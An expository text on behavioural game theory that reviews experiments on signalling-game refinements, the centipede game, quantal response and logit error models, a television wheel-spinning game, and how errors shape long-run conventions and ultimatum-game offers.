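Signalling experiments test a second kind of off-path prediction, about which type of sender made an unexpected move. Banks, Camerer and Porter (1990), in *An Experimental Analysis of Nash Refinements in Signaling Games*, ran 13 sessions in which groups of six formed new random pairs each round. The sender knew which of two equally likely types they were and chose one of three messages. The receiver saw the message and chose one of three replies. Most games lasted ten rounds, and each payoff point was worth 25 cents.

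Six of the games had two equilibria in which both types send the same message, and in each game one equilibrium met a stricter requirement than the other. The table gives the outcomes in rounds 6 to 10. The requirements become stricter from one row to the next, mostly by limiting which type the receiver may believe sent an unexpected message.

| Stricter requirement that only one equilibrium met | That equilibrium | The other equilibrium | Neither |
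|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 73% | 22% | 5% |
| Intuitive criterion | 68% | 3% | 29% |
| Divinity | 43% | 10% | 47% |
| Universal divinity | 37% | 32% | 31% |
| Never a weak best response | 20% | 43% | 37% |
| Stability | 56% | 6% | 38% |

The first column describes stable equilibria throughout, because an equilibrium that meets the strictest requirement also meets all the others. Their share ranged from 20 to 73 percent, so something about the games other than the refinement determined how often people played them. The first five rows are therefore not evidence that people follow refinements up to a certain level of sophistication.

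The first game also contains an empty threat. In the less refined equilibrium, senders avoid one message because receivers would answer it with a reply that earns the receiver nothing, whichever type of sender it came from. The best reply earns the receiver 1 or 2 points. In the last five rounds, receivers saw this message 47 times and never chose the reply that earns nothing. About a fifth of senders still avoided the message, although sending it would have earned them one more point.

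The game for the intuitive criterion shows more clearly how errors depend on payoffs. The sender's payoff comes first.

| | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 sends A | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| Type 2 sends A | 1, 0 | 3, 2 | 2, 1 |
| Type 1 sends B | 1, 2 | 2, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Type 2 sends B | 0, 1 | 3, 1 | 2, 6 |
| Type 1 sends C | 1, 6 | 4, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Type 2 sends C | 0, 0 | 4, 1 | 0, 6 |

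In one equilibrium, both types send B and get reply 3. To sustain it, the receiver must believe that an unexpected A probably came from type 1, and so choose reply 1. The intuitive criterion rejects this belief because type 1 already earns 3 and could earn at most 2 by sending A, while type 2 earns 2 and could earn 3. The receiver should therefore attribute A to type 2 and choose reply 2, and then type 2 wants to send A. In the equilibrium that survives, both types send A and get reply 2.

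If both types intended to send A and trembled uniformly at the same rate, their messages would have the same distribution, with B and C equally common. The senders behaved quite differently:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1, observed | 50% | 18% | 32% |
| Type 1, logit with λ = 1.5 | 45% | 38% | 16% |
| Type 2, observed | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| Type 2, logit with λ = 1.5 | 90% | 8% | 2% |

Type 2 loses a lot by sending any message other than A, and type 1 loses much less. A logit equilibrium with λ = 1.5 per point reproduces the resulting difference in how often the two types send A. It also matches type 2's other messages, but that match is weaker evidence for the model than it seems, because this value of λ suits type 2 particularly well.

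The logit equilibrium mispredicts both senders and receivers. Type 1 senders chose C twice as often as it predicts. Some may not have thought about the receiver's incentives at all, since a sender who regarded the three replies as equally likely would expect 2.33 from C, 2 from B and 1.33 from A. Receivers were far more precise than λ = 1.5 implies. They chose reply 2 after 63 of 65 A messages (97 percent), while the model predicts 69 percent. Banks and colleagues likewise conclude that senders were mostly responsible for the outcomes that fit neither equilibrium. Senders had the harder task, because they had to predict the replies to three messages, while receivers had to interpret only one.

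Errors are not always rarer when they cost more. Goeree and Holt also ran a one-shot signalling game with an equilibrium in which the two types of sender send different messages. Every receiver gave the equilibrium reply, and every sender of the second type sent the equilibrium message. Three of the ten senders of the first type did not, which cost each of them $1.50. The same mistake would have cost the second type only 50 cents. Three choices are very little evidence, but they go against any model in which larger losses make errors rarer.

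### When people settle on the less refined equilibrium

Brandts and Holt (1993), in *Adjustment Patterns and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Signaling Games*, looked for games in which refinements would fail. They changed payoffs without changing which equilibria existed or which of them satisfied the refinements. These changes affected how play developed from round to round, and with some payoffs the less refined equilibrium became the more common one.

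In their explanation, inexperienced senders choose the message that looks best before they know how receivers will reply. If the two types favour different messages, receivers learn to associate each message with a type. Both types may later switch to the same message, but receivers still remember which type used to send the other one. In an experiment they had reported in 1988 and published in 1992, senders had already chosen messages according to their type, although the equilibria required both types to send the same message.

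In the game with messages A, B and C, this process favours the intuitive equilibrium, because A looks best to type 2 and worst to type 1. Small changes to the payoffs can reverse this result. Suppose type 1 gets 2.5 from A whatever the reply, and type 2 gets 3 from A after reply 2 but loses 3 after any other reply. The intuitive criterion still rejects the equilibrium in which both types send B, because only type 2 could gain from A. But type 2 now avoids A from the start, so receivers learn that A comes from type 1 and choose reply 1. Both types then do better with B.

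Logit AQRE leads to B here too. On the path that starts from random choice, each type at first leans towards the message that does well against random replies, much as inexperienced senders do. As λ rises, type 1 loses about 0.5 by mistakenly sending A and type 2 loses about 5, so nearly every A comes from type 1. *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* reanalysed the data from Brandts and Holt and from Banks and colleagues, and found that the equilibrium selected by this path predicts the observed patterns, even where it conflicts with the intuitive criterion.

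The path from random choice is a calculation, however, and λ need not rise with experience as it does along the path. Learning models directly describe how people's play changes with experience. Anderson and Camerer, in *Experience-weighted attraction learning in sender-receiver signaling games*, found that Brandts and Holt's account correctly predicts which way people switch between strategies, but not how fast. Their own model, in which people learn both from the payoffs they receive and from those they could have received, predicted the speed better.

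A sender's potential gain from deviating also seems to affect which equilibrium people play, even when the intuitive criterion gives a clear answer. *Equilibrium dominance in experimental financial markets* describes sessions in which firms knew more about their value than investors did, and could waste money to signal it. The reasoning behind the intuitive criterion often predicted play badly when another equilibrium left everyone better off. The equilibrium people played seemed to depend on how much a valuable firm could earn by deviating and signalling successfully. Investors based their bids mostly on what they had seen firms do in earlier rounds.

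If beliefs come from experience, then what people observe should affect how they play, even when the payoffs stay the same. *Learning Theory and Heterogeneous Play in a Signaling-Game Experiment* (Fudenberg and Vespa, 2019) tested this in a game where the sender chose In or Out. In one treatment, senders drew a new type every round and so gained experience as both types. In the other, each sender kept the same type throughout, so a sender who always chose Out never learned how receivers would respond to In from that type. More senders chose Out when types were fixed. Every equilibrium model of errors, whether it uses trembles or quantal response, predicts the same play in both treatments because it assumes that players have correct beliefs about each other's choices.

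## The centipede game

In the trust and threat games, play depends on how likely one person is to make a mistake at the last move. The centipede game has more moves, so the possibility of a mistake at the end can affect every earlier decision. Two players take turns. On each turn, a player can take the larger of two piles of money, which ends the game and leaves the other player with the smaller pile, or pass, which doubles both piles. Robert Rosenthal proposed the game in 1981, and its name comes from a version with 100 moves.

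McKelvey and Palfrey ran the first experiment, reported in *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game* (1992). The table gives the payoffs in cents for their four-move game and how often people took the money when they reached each move.

| Move | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets | Rate of taking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: player 1 takes | 40 | 10 | 7% |
| 2: player 2 takes | 20 | 80 | 38% |
| 3: player 1 takes | 160 | 40 | 64% |
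| 4: player 2 takes | 80 | 320 | 75% |
| Nobody takes | 640 | 160 | |

At the last move, player 2 should take, because taking gives 320 cents and passing gives 160. Player 1 should therefore take 160 cents at the third move rather than end up with 80. The same reasoning applies at the second move and the first, so in equilibrium player 1 takes 40 cents immediately. Only 20 of 281 games ended that way, and both players earn more in any game that reaches the third move.

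Westveld and Hoff (2010) report in *A Statistical View of Learning in the Centipede Game* that the 58 students kept the same role for nine or ten games and never met the same opponent twice, so nobody could build a reputation with any opponent.

### What the error models predict

In the noisy Nash model, everyone intends to take at every move but chooses at random with probability ε. The rate of taking is then 1 − ε/2 at all four moves, so it can't be below 50 percent. But people took in only about 35 percent of their decisions. The model therefore fits best when ε = 1, which means that everyone always chose at random.

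Suppose instead that players anticipate errors, and that player 2 passes by mistake at the last move with probability f. Passing at the third move then gives player 1 an expected payoff of

80(1 − f) + 640f = 80 + 560f

Passing at the third move is worth more than 160 cents on average if f is above one seventh. In the experiment, 14 of the 57 people who reached the last move passed, so f was about 0.25 and passing at the third move was worth about 218 cents on average.

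Uniform trembles still don't produce the observed pattern. If the error probability is below one seventh, everyone intends to take at every move. If it is above one seventh, everyone intends to pass at the first three moves and take at the last, so an error probability of 25 percent gives take rates of 25, 25, 25 and 75 percent. The exception is an error probability of exactly one seventh, where player 1 is indifferent at the third move. Some equilibria then have rising take rates and fit quite well, but they disappear if the probability changes even slightly.

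AQRE, with its separate quantal response at each decision, produces rising rates without this coincidence. With λ = 1.7 per dollar, the calculation runs backwards from the last move:

- At move 4, taking is worth $1.60 more than passing, so player 2 takes with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1.7 × 1.60)) = 0.94.
- At move 3, passing is worth 0.94 × 0.80 + 0.06 × 6.40, or about $1.15. Taking is worth $1.60, so player 1 takes with probability 0.68.
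- At move 2, passing is worth about $1.25 and taking is worth $0.80, so player 2 takes with probability 0.32.
- At move 1, passing is worth about $1.06 and taking is worth $0.40, so player 1 takes with probability 0.25.

Passing is the better choice at the first two moves but a mistake at the last two. In this model, most people who pass early are therefore responding sensibly to the chance of a later error, while people who take immediately are making a mistake.

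### A few altruists and their imitators

McKelvey and Palfrey's first explanation, in 1992, was that a few players are altruists who always pass, and that everyone knows this. Selfish players then have a reason to imitate the altruists.

Suppose 5 percent of people are altruists. If selfish players always took at the second move, only altruists would pass there. Player 1 would then expect player 2 to pass again and would pass at the third move, so a selfish player 2 would do better to pass at the second. If selfish players always passed at the second move, player 1 would still think there was only a 5 percent chance of facing an altruist and would take at the third move.

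In equilibrium, selfish players in the second role therefore pass just often enough to leave player 1 indifferent at the third move. That requires player 1 to believe, after seeing a pass, that player 2 is an altruist with probability one seventh:

0.05 / P(pass) = 1/7

So 35 percent of second players pass, including the altruists, and 65 percent take. Selfish second players are also indifferent only if player 1 takes at the third move six sevenths of the time. At the last move every selfish player takes, and selfish players are again six sevenths of those who get there. At the first move, passing is worth about 69 cents, more than taking, so nobody takes.

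Without errors, the predicted rates are 0, 65, 86 and 86 percent. The selfish players' imitation of altruists makes player 1 indifferent for any small share of altruists within a certain range, whereas uniform trembles can do so only by coincidence. McKelvey and Palfrey also allowed for random errors that become rarer with experience. *Non-Equilibrium Play in Centipede Games* (Iriberri, Kovarik and Garcia-Pola, 2016) reports that the 1992 explanation needed about 5 percent altruists. *Do Unto Others Before They Do Unto You* (1994), an article in Caltech's magazine *Engineering & Science*, gives a similar figure for individual subjects. Of the 138 people in all versions of the experiment, nine never took the money and one took it at every opportunity.

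### Taking away the reason to be generous

Altruists pass because passing makes the total grow. Mark Fey, McKelvey and Palfrey therefore designed a version, published in 1996, in which the total stays the same. The two piles start equal, and each pass moves a quarter of the smaller pile to the larger one. An altruist gains nothing for the group by passing, and someone who cares about fairness should take at once, while the piles are equal. Selfish players should also take at once.

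More than half of the games nevertheless continued beyond the first move. The rate of taking then rose quickly, and all the games ended early. Anticipated errors explain this pattern well, while altruism explains it poorly. Suppose each pile starts at 100. If player 1 passes, he gets 75 if player 2 takes, but can take about 144 if player 2 also passes. Passing is therefore better than taking if player 2 passes more than 36 percent of the time. At the second move, player 2 can take 125. If he passes, he gets 56 if player 1 then takes, but can take about 158 if player 1 passes, so passing is better only if player 1 passes more than 68 percent of the time. The possibility of errors can therefore justify the first pass without justifying the second.

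Fey and his co-authors compared QRE with modified versions of "always take", and a version of QRE fitted best. They assumed that some people are more error-prone than others and that errors become less common with practice. As Palfrey told Engineering & Science, "You don't have to hypothesize altruists or other extraneous factors."

### How well the models fit

Altruism doesn't explain play in the constant-sum game, but it may still have influenced play in the original one. In *A Payoff Uncertainty Explanation of Results in Experimental Centipede Games*, Zauner (1999) reanalysed the 1992 data using a model in which players know their own preferences but are uncertain about other players'. This is the private-payoff interpretation of quantal response, with normally distributed noise. In *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games*, McKelvey and Palfrey fitted logit AQRE to the same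 data and concluded that it could account for behaviour they had earlier attributed to altruism.

They also fitted a two-parameter model that combines logit errors with a small share of altruists. The 1998 article printed the wrong predicted rates for this model, which McKelvey and Palfrey (2015) corrected in an erratum. Goeree and colleagues later fitted the Luce rule, in which choices depend on payoff ratios, with a single power k of 1.16 for both the four-move game and a six-move version. The next table compares the predicted rates of taking in the four-move game and gives log-likelihoods for both games. A log-likelihood closer to zero means a better fit. The figures for anticipated uniform trembles and the log-likelihoods for the Luce rule are calculated from the published rates.

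| | Move 1 | Move 2 | Move 3 | Move 4 | Log-likelihood, four moves | Log-likelihood, six moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 7% | 38% | 64% | 75% | | |
| Noisy Nash | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | −527 | −797 |
| Anticipated uniform trembles, 31% errors (23% in the six-move game) | 31% | 31% | 31% | 69% | −472 | −613 |
| Logit AQRE | 25% | 32% | 68% | 94% | −425 | −534 |
| Zauner's model | 21% | 30% | 68% | 94% | −418 | −506 |
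| Logit AQRE with altruists | 9% | 31% | 78% | 94% | −403 | −454 |
| Luce rule | 16% | 27% | 37% | 69% | −426 | −495 |

Assuming that players anticipate errors improves the fit considerably, and so does assuming that they make costly errors less often. But AQRE explains the direction in which the rates of taking change better than their level. It predicts more than three times as much taking at the first move as McKelvey and Palfrey observed, and far too few passes at the last move.

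Adding altruists raises the log-likelihood by 22 points in the four-move game and 80 in the six-move game, a large improvement for one extra parameter. The estimated shares of altruists are only 4 and 3 percent, respectively. Errors alone can therefore produce the main pattern, but a model with both errors and altruism fits the original data better. Even that model predicts that 94 percent of people take at the last move, whereas 75 percent did.

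Westveld and Hoff also improved the fit without altruists, by letting precision differ between the two roles and change with experience. This raised the log-likelihood in the four-move game to −380. For the middle of a session, their average estimates imply rates of about 7, 35, 67 and 89 percent, which are very close to the data except at the last move. Precision rose by about 3.4 percent with each game, consistent with later games tending to end sooner.

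Westveld and Hoff estimated an initial λ of about 3.3 per dollar for player 1 and 1.1 for player 2. The experimenters assigned the roles at random, so there is no obvious reason why people in one role should be three times as precise. The difference may arise because player 2 decides over larger sums. If people's errors depend partly on payoff ratios, larger sums would make player 2 seem less precise per dollar. Westveld and Hoff also found large differences between people in the same role, which neither a common λ nor a separate λ for each role can explain.

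### More money at the same decision

The six-move game can be used to test how errors change with the stakes, because its last four moves are the four-move game with every payoff multiplied by four. Players passed at both of the first two moves in 261 of the 281 games, so selection can't explain much of any difference in play between these last four moves and the four-move game.

Players took at those last four moves 21, 53, 73 and 85 percent of the time, compared with 7, 38, 64 and 75 percent in the four-move game. In another four-move version with higher payoffs, 15 percent took at the first move, according to EconPort, an online teaching resource. So larger stakes bring people somewhat closer to the equilibrium.

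Logit greatly exaggerates this effect. With λ still at 1.7, it predicts that quadrupling the payoffs raises the rates to about 67, 93 and then almost 100 percent at both of the last two moves. To fit the six-move data, λ has to fall to 0.61, far outside the range of plausible values for the four-move game. The Luce rule predicts no change at all. It also predicts far too little taking late in the game. At the second-to-last move it predicts 37 percent, but the observed rates were 64 percent in the four-move game and 73 percent in the six-move game. Still, the Luce rule fits the combined data better than logit. Its log-likelihood is about −921 with one value of k for both games, compared with −959 for logit with a separate λ for each game.

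The effect seems to continue at much higher stakes. Goeree and colleagues cite a 2002 experiment by James Parco, Amnon Rapoport and William Stein with potential payoffs of thousands of dollars. People took more often, but most still didn't take at the first move.

### Errors or limited reasoning

A player may also pass because of wrong beliefs about the opponent. In a level-k model, where people reason only a few steps ahead, a player who expects the opponent to move at random will pass several times while best responding without error. Iriberri and colleagues argue that neither the original payoffs nor the constant-sum ones can separate this explanation from QRE.

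One experiment used 16 centipede games in which the explanations predict different choices. The total payoff grew with each pass in some games, and in others it shrank, stayed constant or went up and down. Only some games started with equal payoffs. Subjects chose when they would take in each game and didn't learn what others had chosen until the end, so their choices show how they reasoned before they had any experience.

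In most of the games, only about 10 percent of people planned to take at the first opportunity. Iriberri and colleagues then estimated a mixture model in which the candidate explanations for each person's choices were equilibrium play, altruism, QRE, level-k reasoning and imitation of altruists. Level-k and QRE explained most of the departures from equilibrium, but for different people. Altruism and other preferences explained very little. This is hard to reconcile with the 1992 fits, which improved when altruists were included. However, those fits did not allow for limited reasoning, and adding altruists may have made up for its absence.

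The two experiments also differ in how subjects made their choices. McKelvey and Palfrey used the direct response method, in which subjects decide only when play reaches them. Iriberri and colleagues used the strategy method, in which subjects commit to a plan beforehand. The strategy method shows what subjects would have done at moves that play never reached, but it may change how they play.

Hu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games*, tested this with six games and three ways of choosing. In a six-move game, each player has three decisions. Under the direct method, people make them as they arise. Under the full strategy method, they answer "take" or "pass" for all three in advance, even for moves that their own earlier choice would prevent. Under the reduced strategy method, they choose in advance whether to take at their first, second or third turn,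 or never.

Standard theory predicts no difference, because the equilibrium outcome is the same under all three methods. Hu and colleagues based their prediction on the dynamic cognitive hierarchy, which extends level-k reasoning to sequential games. Its least sophisticated players choose at random. Under the direct method, they take at their first turn half the time and pass all three times with probability one eighth. When they instead choose at random among the four plans, each of these outcomes has probability one quarter, so games last longer. More sophisticated players expect this and also take later.

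Quantal response can predict a shift in the same direction. In the logit equilibrium of McKelvey and Palfrey's four-move game at λ = 1.7, the rates of taking at the four moves are about 6, 10, 41 and 82 percent if players choose among reduced plans, compared with 25, 32, 68 and 94 percent if they decide move by move.

Games did last longer under the reduced method than under the other two in all six games that Hu and colleagues chose. The direct and full methods, which the cognitive hierarchy predicts will give the same results, differed significantly in only one game. The hierarchy was less accurate about which games would show the largest effects. A version with logit errors solved that problem and fitted the data better than either AQRE or the original hierarchy. As in the one-shot games with simultaneous moves, limited reasoning and payoff-sensitive errors explain play better together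 than either does alone.

These results are also a reason for caution about the 16-game study, whose subjects chose among reduced plans. Iriberri and colleagues found no difference between their subjects' choices and initial play in earlier experiments. But Hu and colleagues note that García-Pola and others later compared the methods directly and found that subjects took earlier under the direct method in three of four games.

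### A wheel on television

Laboratory subjects may make mistakes because they have little money at stake. For *High-Stakes Failures of Backward Induction*, Klein Teeselink, Van Dolder and colleagues (2026) therefore studied the American television show *The Price Is Right*. In one round, three contestants take turns spinning a wheel marked with the multiples of 5 from 5 to 100. After one spin, a contestant can stop or spin again and add the result. The highest total that does not exceed 100 wins a place in a final with prizes worth tens of thousands of dollars. As in the centipede game, everyone sees every move, and working backwards gives the equilibrium. The first contestant should stop at 70 or more, and the second should stop at 60 or more if that beats the first contestant's score.

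The data cover 10,071 plays of the game since 1979. First contestants made the equilibrium choice 93.4 percent of the time. Their error rate was about 27 percent when their first spin was close to the point where they should stop, and an implied 1.3 percent otherwise. For second contestants, the corresponding rates were about 21 and 0.6 percent. A uniform tremble would make the rates equal, so these data are strong evidence that people err less when the better choice is clearer and a mistake would lose them more.

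AQRE also predicts more frequent errors near the stopping point. In a typical recent season, stopping at 65 lowers a first contestant's expected winnings by $393, and stopping at 60 lowers them by $1,189. Klein Teeselink and colleagues estimated λ at 1.38 per thousand dollars, which gives error rates of about 37 and 16 percent for these losses under the logit formula. The model described second contestants well, but first contestants whose first spin was 60, 65 or 70 spun again 25 to 30 percentage points less often than it predicted.

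Tenorio and Cason's *To Spin or Not to Spin?*, an earlier study of far fewer episodes, suggested that contestants would rather lose to someone else than go over 100 on their own second spin. Klein Teeselink and colleagues added this preference to AQRE and estimated that going over 100 felt like losing an extra $803. The addition improved the predictions for first contestants but worsened them for second contestants, who face the same risk but avoided it much less.

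Adding limited foresight to AQRE improved the fit more than adding a dislike of going over 100. A first contestant who thinks only about beating the second, and forgets about the third, will settle for a lower score. The second contestant has only one opponent left, so looking one step ahead is enough. With 41 percent of decisions treated as short-sighted, AQRE closely matched the choices of both contestants. The log-likelihood rose from −1,964 for AQRE alone to −1,843 with the dislike of going over 100 and −1,794 with limited foresight. Limited foresight still fit better when the researchers assumed strong risk aversion, changed the value of the prizes or let precision differ between contestants. The estimated share of short-sighted decisions fell from 65 percent in the earliest quarter of the period to 18 percent in the latest, perhaps because contestants had watched more episodes or discussed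 the best strategy.

Tenorio and Cason also had people play the wheel game in a laboratory, and found that the pattern of mistakes depended little on the stakes. Logit with a fixed λ per dollar can't explain this, because a λ that fits the television decisions would make laboratory choices almost random.

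## Errors in populations that settle on a convention

In the centipede game, an error affects a single play. When a large population plays the same game for years, errors can also move everyone from one equilibrium to another. Economists call an equilibrium a convention when a whole population follows it, such as driving on the left or driving on the right. Everyone makes a best response under either convention, so best responses alone can't explain why one lasts longer than the other, which also depends on which errors people make.

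### Counting errors and adding up their costs

Suppose 100 people deal with each other at random, and each uses one of two payment apps. A deal gives each person 2 if both use app A, 1 if both use app B, and 0 if their apps differ. In every round, a few people reconsider and choose the app that does better against what everybody used in the last round. If a share x uses A, then A gives 2x on average and B gives 1 − x, so A is better when x is above one third. Without errors, everyone ends up on the same app and stays there.

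Now suppose people occasionally choose the wrong app. Moving from B to A takes 34 errors, because once 34 users have chosen A, it is the better choice and the others switch to it. Moving from A to B takes 67 errors. If every error has the same small probability ε, the chance of leaving is on the order of ε³⁴ for B and ε⁶⁷ for A. As ε shrinks, the population spends almost all of its time on A, which theorists call stochastically stable. Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob developed this method with uniform errors in 1993, as did Peyton Young.

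In the same year, Lawrence Blume used the logit rule instead. Under this rule, an error that reduces a player's payoff by c has a probability of roughly exp(−λc), so the probability of a series of errors depends on the sum of the losses. The first person to leave B gives up 1. The second gives up 0.97, because there is already one A user, and the 34th gives up only 0.01. The losses from the 34 errors add up to 17.17. The first person to leave A gives up 2, and the losses from the 67 errors add up to 67.67, so A is again the harder convention to leave.

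The two rules select the same convention in every game of this kind, with one population and two actions. If an error lowers a player's payoff by a at one convention and by b at the other, the numbers of errors needed to leave them are in the ratio a to b, and the summed losses are in the ratio a² to b². Both rules therefore select the convention where an error lowers the payoff more, which can be the worse convention for everybody. In the earlier example of the joint project, an error lowers a player's payoff by 1 when everyone joins and by 3 when everyone stays out, so both rules select staying out.

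Errors can take an extremely long time to move a population from one convention to another. If all 100 people reconsidered in every round and chose the wrong app 5 percent of the time, 34 errors would coincide less than once in a billion billion rounds. Change is much faster if people respond to only a few others. Osawa (2026), in *Sampling Logit Equilibrium and Endogenous Payoff Distortion*, studies people who observe a small random sample of choices and make a logit response to it. With a sample of two, a single A user is enough to make A look better. If 1 percent of people use A, about 2 percent of samples include an A user, so A spreads even when almost nobody uses it at first. For a class of two-action games that includes this one, Osawa proves that there is only one equilibrium, which approaches the convention on A as the logit noise vanishes.

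### When the two rules select different conventions

The rules can make different predictions when people have different preferences. *An Experimental Investigation of Stochastic Adjustment Dynamics* (Lim and Neary, 2016) used a game in which 20 people each choose one of two languages and interact with all the others. Each person's payoff is the average over the other 19 people, and a mismatch gives zero. In one version, a majority of 15 get 0.58 for each match in the language they prefer and 0.42 for each match in the other. For the minority of five, these payoffs are 0.80 and 0.20.

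Three conventions are possible: everyone speaks the majority's language, everyone speaks the minority's, or each group speaks its own. The table shows what it takes to move between them if people reconsider one at a time.

| Move | Errors needed | Summed cost |
|---|---|---|
| From the minority's language to separate languages | 8 | 1.89 |
| From separate languages to the majority's language | 1 | 0.01 |
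| Total | 9 | 1.90 |
| From the majority's language to separate languages | 4 | 0.48 |
| From separate languages to the minority's language | 7 | 1.11 |
| Total | 11 | 1.60 |

With uniform errors, the population settles on the majority's language, because it takes fewer errors to reach that convention than to leave it. With logit errors, it settles on the minority's language instead, because the 11 errors needed to reach that convention lose less payoff on average. When everyone speaks the majority's language, members of the minority get a payoff of only 0.20, so they have little to lose by switching.

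A second example concerns bargaining. In *Conventional contracts, intentional behavior and logit choice*, Hwang, Lim and colleagues model two populations whose members meet in pairs and get nothing unless both name the same division. They distinguish errors in any direction from errors in which people only demand more than their best response would give them. Suppose owners could get at most 100 and workers at most 50, and that every 2 units an owner gives up are worth 1 to a worker. The table gives the long-run payoffs of an owner and a worker.

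| | Errors in any direction | Errors only towards higher demands |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform errors | 50, 25 | 50, 25 |
| Logit errors | 41, 29 | 33, 33 |

(The two kinds of uniform error lead to different divisions in general, but they coincide when the trade-off is a straight line.)

If people only ever ask for slightly more than they have, about half of one population must err before the other side gives way, whatever the current convention. Conventions then differ only in how much people lose by erring. Someone who breaks with a settled convention loses their share under it, so the side with the smaller share loses less. The hardest convention to leave is therefore the one whose smaller share is largest, which is the equal split in the last cell.

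### Error rates that can select anything

According to Lim and Neary, James Bergin and Barton Lipman showed in 1996 that any equilibrium can be selected if error rates are allowed to depend on the state of the population in a suitable way.

In the payment app example, suppose people err with probability ε while A is the better choice and with probability ε² while B is. Leaving A still takes 67 errors, which have a probability on the order of ε⁶⁷. Leaving B takes only 34 errors, but their probability is on the order of ε⁶⁸. The population therefore spends almost all of its time on B, although B pays half as much.

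Without an independent reason to expect particular error rates, the method predicts nothing. Bergin and Lipman asked for economically justified restrictions on those rates, so researchers have to derive the rates from a theory or measure them.

The logit rule is one such restriction, but it makes errors rarer at A, where they reduce payoffs more, and the example requires the opposite. Van Damme and Weibull's model of control costs gives another. All error probabilities in it vanish at the same rate, so some cannot be ε while others are ε², and the number of errors again determines the outcome. The two theories can therefore give different predictions for a case like the language game.

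### Learning to refuse low offers

*Learning To Be Imperfect* (Gale, Binmore and Samuelson, 1995) uses cost-dependent errors to explain behaviour in the ultimatum game. A proposer offers a responder part of a sum of money. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. In the subgame-perfect equilibrium, the proposer offers the smallest possible amount and the responder accepts it, but the most common offer in the first experiment, in 1982, was half.

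Gale and colleagues simulated two large populations, proposers and responders, dividing 40 units. Proposers choose an offer, and responders choose the lowest offer they will accept. Strategies that earn more than average become more common, while a small fraction of each population misreads the game and learns a random strategy. The smallest offer is 1, but any offer can be part of a Nash equilibrium if responders would refuse anything lower.

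The usual offer depended on how often responders erred relative to proposers. It settled at 7 when both erred equally often, at 9 when responders erred ten times as often as proposers, and at 2 or 3 when they erred a tenth as often. When responders erred a hundredth as often, it fell to 1, the subgame-perfect offer.

Gale and colleagues then let each side's error rate fall as the payoff gap between its best and worst strategies grew. Responders lose little by being willing to refuse low offers that hardly anyone makes, so they have less reason to be careful. In all 16 versions of this model, responders erred two to three and a half times as often as proposers, and the offer settled at 9. This was true even with error rates of about one in a million.

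A smaller game shows why refusals can survive. The proposer either offers an equal split, which the responder always accepts and which gives each player 2, or makes a low offer, which gives the proposer 3 and the responder 1 if accepted. If a share y of responders would accept the low offer, the low offer gives the proposer 3y on average, so the equal split is better for the proposer when y is below two thirds.

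Two forces act on y when nearly all proposers offer the equal split. Proposers' errors produce a few low offers, and responders who accept them do better, which pushes y up. Responders' own errors are evenly spread between accepting and refusing, which pulls y towards one half. These forces balance when

responders' error rate / proposers' error rate = y(1 − y) / [(2 − 3y)(2y − 1)]

For y between one half and two thirds, the right-hand side is at least about 5.8. If responders err less than about 5.8 times as often as proposers, play therefore moves from the equal split to the low offer. If they err more often than that, about 50 to 59 percent of responders would accept a low offer, which is too few to make low offers worthwhile.

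The subgame-perfect equilibrium is also stable in this model, so the outcome depends on where play starts. Gale and colleagues argue that people arrive with habits from everyday bargaining, where responders have more power, and that learning then leads to the more generous outcome. They also warn against relying on the offer of 9, or a little over 20 percent, because it depends on errors being evenly spread over the strategies. If a low offer gave the proposer 5 instead of 3 in the smaller game, evenly spread errors could not sustain the equal split. They expect rare shocks to lead to the subgame-perfect equilibrium over a much longer period.

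The model describes the experiments less well. In the model, offers settle well below half and responders refuse almost none of them, but refusals are common in the laboratory. Gale and colleagues attribute the difference to subjects who are still learning.

### Measuring the errors

Laboratory sessions can show what kind of errors people make, although they are too short to show which convention lasts longest. Three experiments studied these errors in groups of 20 people playing a coordination game for 150 or 200 rounds. In all three, more than 90 percent of choices were best responses to the previous round.

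*A behavioral study of “noise” in coordination games* (Mäs and Nax, 2016) found that 96 percent of choices were best responses and that errors were less frequent when they reduced the participant's payoff more. *Random Deviations Improve Micro–Macro Predictions* (Mäs and Helbing, 2020) probably describes the same data, since the design and the 96 percent figure match. Each participant chose red or blue and earned 1 unit for each of four network neighbours who chose the same colour, plus a bonus for choosing their own assigned colour. The estimated logit precision was 1.5 per unit, which implies an error rate of 18 percent when an error reduces the payoff by 1 unit and 1 percent when it reduces it by 3.

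These few errors changed the outcome for whole groups. In one treatment, the participants sat on a circle, and half were assigned red and half blue. With a bonus of 1, everyone choosing their own colour is an equilibrium. But if two nearby blue players switch to red by mistake, the next blue player has three red neighbours and does better by switching too, and the change can spread around the circle. All three groups with this bonus ended up on a single colour. With a bonus of 3, a blue player with three red neighbours still does better with blue, and all three groups kept both colours. The logit model predicted both results, while a model without errors predicted that every group would keep both colours.

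Hwang and colleagues tested their bargaining model with 100 subjects in five sessions. In each session, ten people on each side chose among five divisions for 200 rounds, without knowing what the other side would earn. In every session, people erred less often when errors cost them more. Those whose best response paid relatively little erred about 11 percent of the time, while those whose best response paid well erred 2 or 3 percent of the time.

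However, an additional loss of 10 points lowered the odds of an error by only 3 to 6 percent. If the steepest of these estimates were the λ of an ordinary logit rule, people would choose the worse of two options 35 percent of the time even when doing so made them lose 100 points, about what they earned in an average round. They erred less than 10 percent of the time, so something other than the logit rule must account for most of their accuracy.

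Players also tended to err towards outcomes they preferred. Of 1,012 errors, 844 (83 percent) were demands for at least as much as the best response would have given. If errors had been spread evenly over the other four options, about 62 percent would have been demands of this kind. Differences in payoff can't easily explain this tendency, because once everyone has settled on one division, all the other options earn nothing and the logit rule makes them equally likely.

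Lim and Neary's 240 subjects also erred more often towards the language their group favoured. When their group's less favoured language was the best response, they departed from it 13 to 79 percent of the time, depending on the version of the game. When the favoured language was the best response, they departed from it only 1 to 9 percent of the time. With just two options, the difference could be due to payoffs, since departing from a less favoured language usually means a smaller loss.

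Yet Lim and Neary conclude that their results contradict the logit rule. Errors became rarer as the payoff from the best response rose, but did not become more common as the payoff from the error rose. This evidence is weaker than it seems because the data can hardly separate the two effects. For any one person with a given best response, each additional speaker of that language raises the payoff from the best response and lowers the payoff from the error in a fixed proportion.

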